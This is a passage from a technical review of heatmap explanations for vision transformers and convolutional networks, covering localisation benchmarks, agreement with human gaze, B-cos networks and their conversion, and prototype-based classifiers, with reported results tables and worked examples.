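*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* compares nine convolutional networks with ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16. The test selects the hottest pixels in each heatmap, as many as there are in the human-annotated mask, and measures the fraction that fall inside the mask. A random heatmap therefore scores about the fraction of the image that the mask covers, which averages 0.297 for pets and 0.181 for COVID-19 infections on chest X-rays.

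| Method | Pets: convolutional networks | Pets: ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 | X-rays: convolutional networks | X-rays: ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.357–0.458 | 0.313, 0.315 | 0.219–0.349 | 0.195, 0.203 |
| Saliency | 0.328–0.367 | 0.343, 0.320 | 0.247–0.296 | 0.293, 0.278 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.328–0.358 | 0.350, 0.328 | 0.201–0.235 | 0.211, 0.214 |

With Grad-CAM, both transformers score below every convolutional network and only slightly above chance. The low scores are probably due more to the implementation than to the transformers, because the study takes Grad-CAM from after the last block, which does not work for a standard vision transformer. Shuffling all the pixels also barely changed the transformers' Grad-CAM heatmaps. With saliency and integrated gradients, which don't require a choice of layer, transformers and convolutional networks score about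 the same. The 13-method benchmark, which used a working layer, found almost no difference between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 for Grad-CAM.

The transformers in the scale study were much larger than the convolutional networks, but size had no consistent effect within an architecture. The largest model scored best in only 11 of 90 statistical comparisons of model sizes. Another 48 showed no significant difference, and in the remaining 31 a smaller model did as well or better. Pretraining is a more serious confounder. Both transformers were pretrained, while seven of the nine convolutional networks were trained from scratch. Pretraining on ImageNet raised ResNet-50's Grad-CAM score on pets from 0.373 to 0.458.

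On a third dataset, where the models had to detect a collapsed lung, neither architecture had a clear advantage. All the scores were close to zero, even though most models classified the X-rays reasonably well. The marked areas cover just 1.4% of the image on average, so a small error in position can greatly lower the score. The models may also have used other parts of the X-ray.

### Agreement with human gaze

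Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, compared heatmaps with eye-tracking records for birds, faces and chest X-rays. They tested ResNet-50, ViT-Base and Vision Mamba, which processes image patches as a sequence with a running memory instead of attention. They applied Grad-CAM and two related methods to ResNet-50, and a different form of relevance propagation to each of the other two models, so a difference in scores may come from the model or the heatmap method.

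The X-ray results also depended on how the researchers measured agreement. Vision Mamba's heatmaps had an overlap score of 0.82 out of 1 with a radiologist's gaze, but their correlation with the gaze was −0.01, compared with about 0.35 for ResNet-50 with Score-CAM. Stefani and colleagues conclude that Vision Mamba's heatmaps cover the right region without showing which parts of it matter most. However, two maps that both spread their values fairly evenly over the image would also have high overlap and near-zero correlation.

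Training changed how well the heatmaps matched the radiologist's gaze, even when the architecture and heatmap method stayed the same. For one version of ViT-Base, the researchers froze nearly all the pretrained weights and trained little more than the classifier. Its overlap with the gaze was 0.65, compared with 0.48 for the fully trained version, but its accuracy was lower (73.8% versus 81.3%). Agreement with gaze is evidence only of plausibility, and Stefani and colleagues do not treat a closer match as proof of a better model.

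### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would need to compare models with the same training data, pretraining and augmentations, and similar size and accuracy. They would also have to match normalization and distillation, because either can have a larger effect on how a model combines evidence than the choice between attention and convolution.

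The choice of heatmap method depends on the claim being tested. Testing whether transformers and convolutional networks rely on different regions requires one method that works the same way on both, such as RISE. Comparing the best method for each architecture requires equal effort in choosing layers and settings, using images that are not in the final test. Heatmaps with similar grid sizes would keep differences in resolution from deciding the result. Repeating the test with several replacements for removed pixels would show whether the ranking depends on the replacement.

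Comparing deletion scores across models also requires a reference point for each model. One option is to express a method's improvement over the model's random score as a percentage of the best method's improvement. On the wafers, using RISE as the best method, rollout achieves 67% of RISE's improvement on ViT-Tiny, while Grad-CAM achieves 9% on Swin-Tiny and 3% on ResNet-18. RISE's score is only an estimate of the best possible score, and it would be a poor reference on the product photographs, where Grad-CAM beat it on three of the four models.

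Images in which the evidence for the class is known would make the comparison less dependent on such estimates. With the computer-generated birds in FunnyBirds, researchers can remove a single part, such as the beak, without leaving an unnatural gap, then compare the change in the model's output with the heat on that part. Daroya and colleagues describe two other approaches: pasting objects from one image collection into another, and changing the labels so that only a known alteration predicts the class. They object that these artificial tasks don't fully reflect how people use models on natural images, so the results would still need checking on ordinary photographs.

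## Vision transformers built to explain themselves

The methods in the earlier sections explain a finished model. Researchers can also design a model so that the explanation is part of its computation. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (Karim and Wildes, 2023) calls this approach ante-hoc. In B-cos networks, the class score is an exact sum of contributions from the pixels. Prototype and concept models build the score from an image's similarity to learned parts or named attributes.

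### The B-cos unit

A unit in an ordinary network multiplies its input $x$ by a weight vector $w$. The result, $\|w\|\,\|x\|\cos(x,w)$, can be large because the two vectors point the same way, or merely because the weights are large. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, remove the second possibility. They scale the weights to length one, written $\hat w$, and multiply the result by a power of the cosine:

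$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=(\hat w\cdot x)\,|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}$$

With $B=1$ this is an ordinary linear unit with weights of length one. The usual choice is $B=2$. For the input (3, 4), which has length 5, four different weight vectors give these outputs:

| Weights | Cosine | Output with B = 1 | Output with B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 4.8 | 4.61 |
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 |
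| (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary unit could raise the third output to 5 by lengthening its weights to (1.67, 0). A B-cos unit can reach 5, the length of the input, only by aligning its weights with the input. Training for a high correct-class score therefore pushes the weights toward patterns typical of that class. A larger $B$ strengthens this effect.

### One linear map per image

For one particular input, the cosine in the formula is just a number. The unit then acts like a linear unit with weights $|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}\hat w$, and a whole layer acts like a matrix $W_\ell(x)$. Multiplying the matrices of all layers gives a single matrix for the image:

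$$y=W_L(x)\cdots W_2(x)\,W_1(x)\,x=W(x)\,x,\qquad y^c=\sum_i W_{ci}(x)\,x_i$$

Each term of the last sum is the contribution of one input value to the score of class $c$. Adding these contributions across the colour channels at each pixel gives the heatmap.

Suppose the first layer consists of the units in the first and third rows of the table. With $B=2$, their effective weights are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 0), and their outputs are 5 and 1.8. If a second-layer unit has weights (0.8, 0.6), the cosine between those weights and the two outputs is 0.956, so its effective weights are (0.765, 0.574). Multiplying the two layers' effective weights gives weights of about (0.80, 0.61) on the original input. The input contributions are then 2.41 and 2.45, and their sum, 4.86, equals the second layer's output.

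The pixel contributions add up to the full score only if the network has no bias terms, because a bias adds to the score without coming from any pixel. Black pixels have a value of zero, so they would contribute nothing whatever their weight. B-cos networks therefore pair each colour value with its complement, as $[r,g,b,1-r,1-g,1-b]$.

### How attention fits in

Attention needs little change. With the tokens as the rows of $X$, a head computes

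$$O=A(X)\,X\,W_V$$

For a given image, the attention map $A(X)$ is fixed, so the output is a linear function of the tokens. In *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2023) say their product of matrices fills the gaps in attention rollout by also including the value matrices, the MLPs and the step that turns pixels into tokens.

Holding $A(X)$ fixed has the same drawback as CP-LRP and the decomposition of CLIP's image vector, because a patch's score leaves out its effect on the attention weights.

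Position embeddings are a second difficulty because they add information to the tokens that does not come from the image. The models in *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* avoid them by multiplying the attention weights by a learned table of values for pairs of positions, so the pixel contributions still add up to the score. The models in *B-cos Alignment* keep ordinary position embeddings, so the contributions add up exactly to the score only if the position terms are included. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that explanations in terms of the image alone are therefore incomplete, but they found no harm to the heatmaps in their experiments.

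### Accuracy and localization

The next table compares B-cos vision transformers with ordinary ones, both trained for 90 epochs on ImageNet. The localization test is the grid pointing game with four photographs of different classes. The score is the share of positive heat that falls on the photograph of the class being explained, so an uninformative heatmap scores 25%. A convolutional stem is four convolutional layers that process the image before the transformer does.

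| Model | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: B-cos | Localization: B-cos map | Localization: integrated gradients on B-cos model | Localization: integrated gradients on ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 70.3 | 60.0 | 69.8 | 57.6 | 39.8 |
| ViT-Small | 74.4 | 69.2 | 72.1 | 57.1 | 41.2 |
| ViT-Base | 75.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 55.2 | 42.1 |
| ViT-Large | 75.8 | 75.1 | 74.0 | 56.3 | 41.8 |
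| ViT-Base with stem | 76.8 | 77.1 | 86.5 | 57.9 | 42.0 |
| ViT-Large with stem | 77.9 | 77.8 | 87.3 | 57.4 | 42.0 |

Small models lose a lot of accuracy, and large ones lose almost none. The stem improves localization by about 12 points on the base model. Böhle and colleagues suggest that without the stem, the first attention layers mix patches that look alike but have unrelated content.

This test used weak baselines. The only other method tested on the transformers was rollout, which always averages 25% here because it is not class-specific. The test did not include AttnLRP or LeGrad.

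The earlier study tested more methods, using transformers trained on top of a frozen convolutional network. The built-in maps scored 2.47 times as high as rollout, the best post-hoc method on the same models. That factor implies a score of roughly 62% for the built-in maps, with every other method at or below chance on average. Integrated gradients did much better in the later test, which moved a window of normal image size across each grid instead of shrinking the grid. The built-in maps came first in both studies, but the size of their advantage depends on the set-up.

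The built-in maps also came first in a perturbation test, in which Böhle and colleagues removed up to a quarter of the pixels from the 250 images that each model classified most confidently. The area between the positive and negative perturbation curves was about twice as large for the built-in maps as for the best post-hoc method on the same models. The researchers caution against comparing these areas with those of ordinary transformers, because some models may simply be more stable when pixels are removed.

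### Converting a trained model

Training every model from scratch would be expensive, so Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, convert existing ones:

1. Change the first layer to accept six colour channels. After the usual normalization, each complement is the negative of its colour, so weights of $w/2$ and $-w/2$ give the same result as the old weight $w$.
2. Treat the network as a B-cos network with $B=1$ and biases. This leaves its predictions unchanged.
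3. Set $B$ to 2 and delete the biases.
4. Train the network again on its original task for up to 90 epochs.

The third step makes the explanations useful. On a ResNet-18, fine-tuning without biases gave a localization score of 33.8 with $B=1$ and 87.4 with $B=2$. With $B=2$ and the biases kept, the score was 46.8. Accuracy stayed between 70.7% and 71.5% in all three cases, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference in localization.

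Converted transformers are usually more accurate than B-cos transformers trained from scratch. Arya and colleagues also gave the ordinary models another 90 epochs, which makes the comparison fairer:

| Model | Accuracy: converted | Accuracy: ordinary, equal training | Epochs to match B-cos from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 69.3 | 72.1 | 10 |
| ViT-Small | 75.2 | 76.4 | 10 |
| ViT-Base | 75.3 | 75.8 | 57 |
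| ViT-Large | 75.5 | 75.7 | 66 |
| ViT-Base with stem | 76.7 | 77.2 | not reached |
| ViT-Large with stem | 77.1 | 77.6 | not reached |

With equal training, the ordinary version of each of the eight transformers in the study scored 0.2 to 2.8 points higher. The converted models localized about as well as B-cos models trained from scratch. A transformer run took one to two days on eight A100 GPUs.

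Arya and colleagues converted the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, not a vision transformer. They trained the converted image encoder to reproduce the original's image vectors and left the text encoder unchanged. After training on ImageNet pictures, the converted model classified ImageNet without labelled examples with 59% accuracy, compared with 60% for the original. Accuracy fell more on other images, from 54% to 37% on car models and from 66% to 58% on flowers. Training on three million captioned web images instead gave 52% on ImageNet and 35% on cars.

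The converted CLIP located objects better than Grad-CAM did on the original CLIP, but its maps for the image-text score were diffuse. The sharpest maps explained only the last-layer value vectors that best matched the text, rather than the score itself. CLIP Surgery also produced clearer maps of the object by explaining something other than the score.

### Scores built from prototypes and concepts

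A prototype model classifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts it has learned, such as a striped wing. In the basic design, ProtoPNet, each class has several prototype vectors $p_j$. The model finds the patch token $z_i$ that is most similar to each prototype and adds up the similarities with learned weights:

$$s_j=\max_i\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,p_j),\qquad y^c=\sum_j w_{cj}\,s_j$$

If two prototypes for "barn swallow" have similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 and weights of 1, they add 1.6 to that class's score. The explanation consists of these terms, the matched patches, and the training images that show what each prototype stands for. The sum is exact by construction, but it doesn't establish what a prototype means to a person.

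This design works poorly on a vision transformer without changes. Xue, Huang and colleagues (2022) found that prototypes often matched the background and gave scattered responses on the object. Their model, *ProtoPFormer*, compares one set of prototypes with the class token and another with the patch tokens, then adds the two scores. It uses attention rollout to select foreground patches (81 for bird pictures) and ignores the rest. The class-token score does not correspond to any location in the image, and the choice of foreground patches is subject to rollout's weaknesses.

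Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, object that ProtoPFormer's prototypes need not resemble any real patch. Their model, ProtoViT, replaces each trained prototype with the closest match from a training image. Each prototype has up to four parts, which the model matches one by one to different patches near each other. Cosine similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would add up to a prototype score of 3.0.

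The table shows accuracy on 200 bird species and 196 car models. DeiT and CaiT are the underlying vision transformers.

| Model | Birds: ordinary | Birds: ProtoPFormer | Birds: ProtoViT | Cars: ordinary | Cars: ProtoPFormer | Cars: ProtoViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 80.6 | 82.3 | 82.9 | 86.2 | 88.5 | 89.0 |
| DeiT-Small | 84.3 | 84.9 | 85.4 | 90.1 | 90.9 | 91.8 |
| CaiT-XXS | 84.0 | 84.8 | 85.8 | 90.2 | 91.0 | 92.4 |

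Prototypes therefore do not reduce accuracy on these tasks. ProtoViT's small lead on birds is less certain because Ma and colleagues used cropped bird pictures, while the other figures come from the ProtoPFormer study, which did not crop them. Both tasks involve objects with similar parts, so the results may not carry over to a collection as varied as ImageNet.

The Concept Transformer replaces learned parts with human-named attributes, such as wing colour. Xue and colleagues describe it as enforcing an additive relation between tokens and concepts, so each concept's share of the prediction is visible. The model needs attribute annotations, which are expensive to produce, and Xue and colleagues could not run it on their dog and car datasets because those have none. The additive form determines how the concept scores combine, but it does not guarantee that a score labelled "red wing" responds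 only to red wings.

### What the highlighted patch encodes

A prototype matches a token, and the explanation highlights the image patch that the token came from. However, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* that a prototype's response often depends on parts of the image outside the highlighted region. Grad-CAM has the same problem, since a late patch token can hold information about the whole image.

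ProtoViT explicitly makes each patch comparison depend on the whole image. Before matching, it subtracts the class token, which summarizes the image, from every patch token. Accuracy drops substantially without this step.

Ma and colleagues ran the benchmark's test, which uses gradients to find image changes that disturb the prototypes. The table gives the percentage change in each prototype's location and activation, where lower is better, and the accuracy before and after. The other models use convolutional networks.

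| Model | Location change | Activation change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoViT | 21.7 | 2.9 | 85.4 | 82.8 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 80.8 | 76.0 |

ProtoViT's activations are the most stable, but TesNet's locations move less than ProtoViT's. Ma and colleagues accept that their model is not immune to this problem, but reply that deep convolutional networks share it because cells in their late layers also draw on the whole image. This rebuts the claim that transformers are worse, but the highlighted patch can still mislead.

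*COMIX* (2025) combines the two families by building prototypes on a B-cos encoder. It uses the encoder's linear map to trace each feature back to the pixels, which avoids the assumption that a feature describes the image patch at its own position.

### Training for better explanations

Some researchers change the training instead of the architecture. Arya and colleagues describe methods that reward a model for smooth or consistent heatmaps, or for using the right part of the image. ProtoPFormer has a similar training term, which penalizes prototypes whose responses spread widely and pairs of prototypes for the same class whose centres are close together. The second penalty is 2 minus the squared distance between the centres, so a pair one grid cell apart incurs a penalty of 1 and a pair two cells apart incurs none.

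B-cos networks also needed such a change. In some early models, the edges of the image added a large positive contribution to every class, and the object then subtracted from the wrong classes. The heatmaps correctly highlighted the edges but showed little about the object. Böhle and colleagues changed the training targets so that wrong classes no longer needed strongly negative scores, and the heatmaps then highlighted the object.

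Small details can matter as much. In a converted ResNet-18, moving the feature averaging from after the final layer to before it lowered the localization score from 86.8 to 63.8, while accuracy stayed at 71.5%. These figures come from single training runs.

Other models produce an attention map with each prediction. According to Ma and colleagues, INTR learns one attention query per class and uses it to find that class's patterns in the image. They object that these maps show where the important pixels are but not how the model uses them.

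A B-cos map also shows how strong the evidence for a class is. For a grid of four pictures, the positive contributions added up to 13.6 for "black swan", 7.0 for "digital clock", 5.2 for "lion" and 3.3 for "forklift". Rescaling each heatmap separately, as is usual, hides the roughly fourfold difference between the swan and the forklift.

### What "faithful by design" guarantees

The B-cos sum is exact for one image, but it may not predict what happens when the image changes. For example, the unit with weights (1, 0) outputs 1.8 for the input (3, 4), with contributions of 1.8 and 0. Removing the second input raises the output to 3, even though its contribution was 0, because the cosine rises from 0.6 to 1. The second input had lowered the output through the cosine, which the explanation treats as fixed. Attention weights can have the same effect, since removing a patch changes how much attention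 the others receive.

*SIC* (2025), a similarity-based classifier built on B-cos layers, answers this objection in its appendix. The matrix depends on the input but stays fixed while the model computes that input's output, and the explanation covers only that output. On this view, the B-cos map meets the formal requirements for an attribution in the same way as an ordinary linear model.

The reply is sound as an account of how the model produced this score. But many people want to learn other things from a heatmap, for example whether the classifier would still recognize the cow without the grass. The perturbation test provides evidence about that, while the algebra does not. The test results are encouraging, but they cover only confidently classified images and the removal of at most a quarter of the pixels.

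Like a B-cos network, an ordinary network with ReLU units and no biases has an exact linear summary for each image. That summary equals input times gradient, a method with noisy heatmaps. The B-cos designers acknowledge this and base their argument on alignment instead. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the approach to networks that process graphs, argues that the weights of a ReLU network generally have no comparable interpretation. The case for B-cos heatmaps therefore depends on what training does to the weights, which has to be checked for each model.

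Böhle and colleagues warn that convincing explanations of single images could create a "false sense of security". Such explanations do not guarantee how the model will behave on new inputs, or show which features it relies on across a whole collection of images.

### The price of switching

A user might give up more accuracy than these comparisons show. The ordinary transformers in them reached 70% to 78% on ImageNet after short training, while the vision transformer that Ghiasi and colleagues studied reached 84%. Results on convolutional networks suggest that the accuracy loss grows with better training. Conversion lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe by 3.6 points, from 80.9% to 77.3%, although the same network with older training gained slightly. A B-cos version of ConvNeXt-Tiny was 5 points less accurate than the original. Böhle and colleagues attribute that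 gap to a training recipe tuned for the original design and expect it to shrink with similar tuning for the B-cos version.

Retraining also needs suitable data and, for large models, a lot of time. A 90-epoch run of the converted CLIP on the captioned web images took 28 days on older processors. The method has spread to other kinds of model, and *B-cos LM* (2025) converts pre-trained language models for particular tasks. But a converted network is a new model with its own predictions, so its heatmap cannot explain a decision that an ordinary vision transformer has already made. Explaining that decision still requires a post-hoc method.
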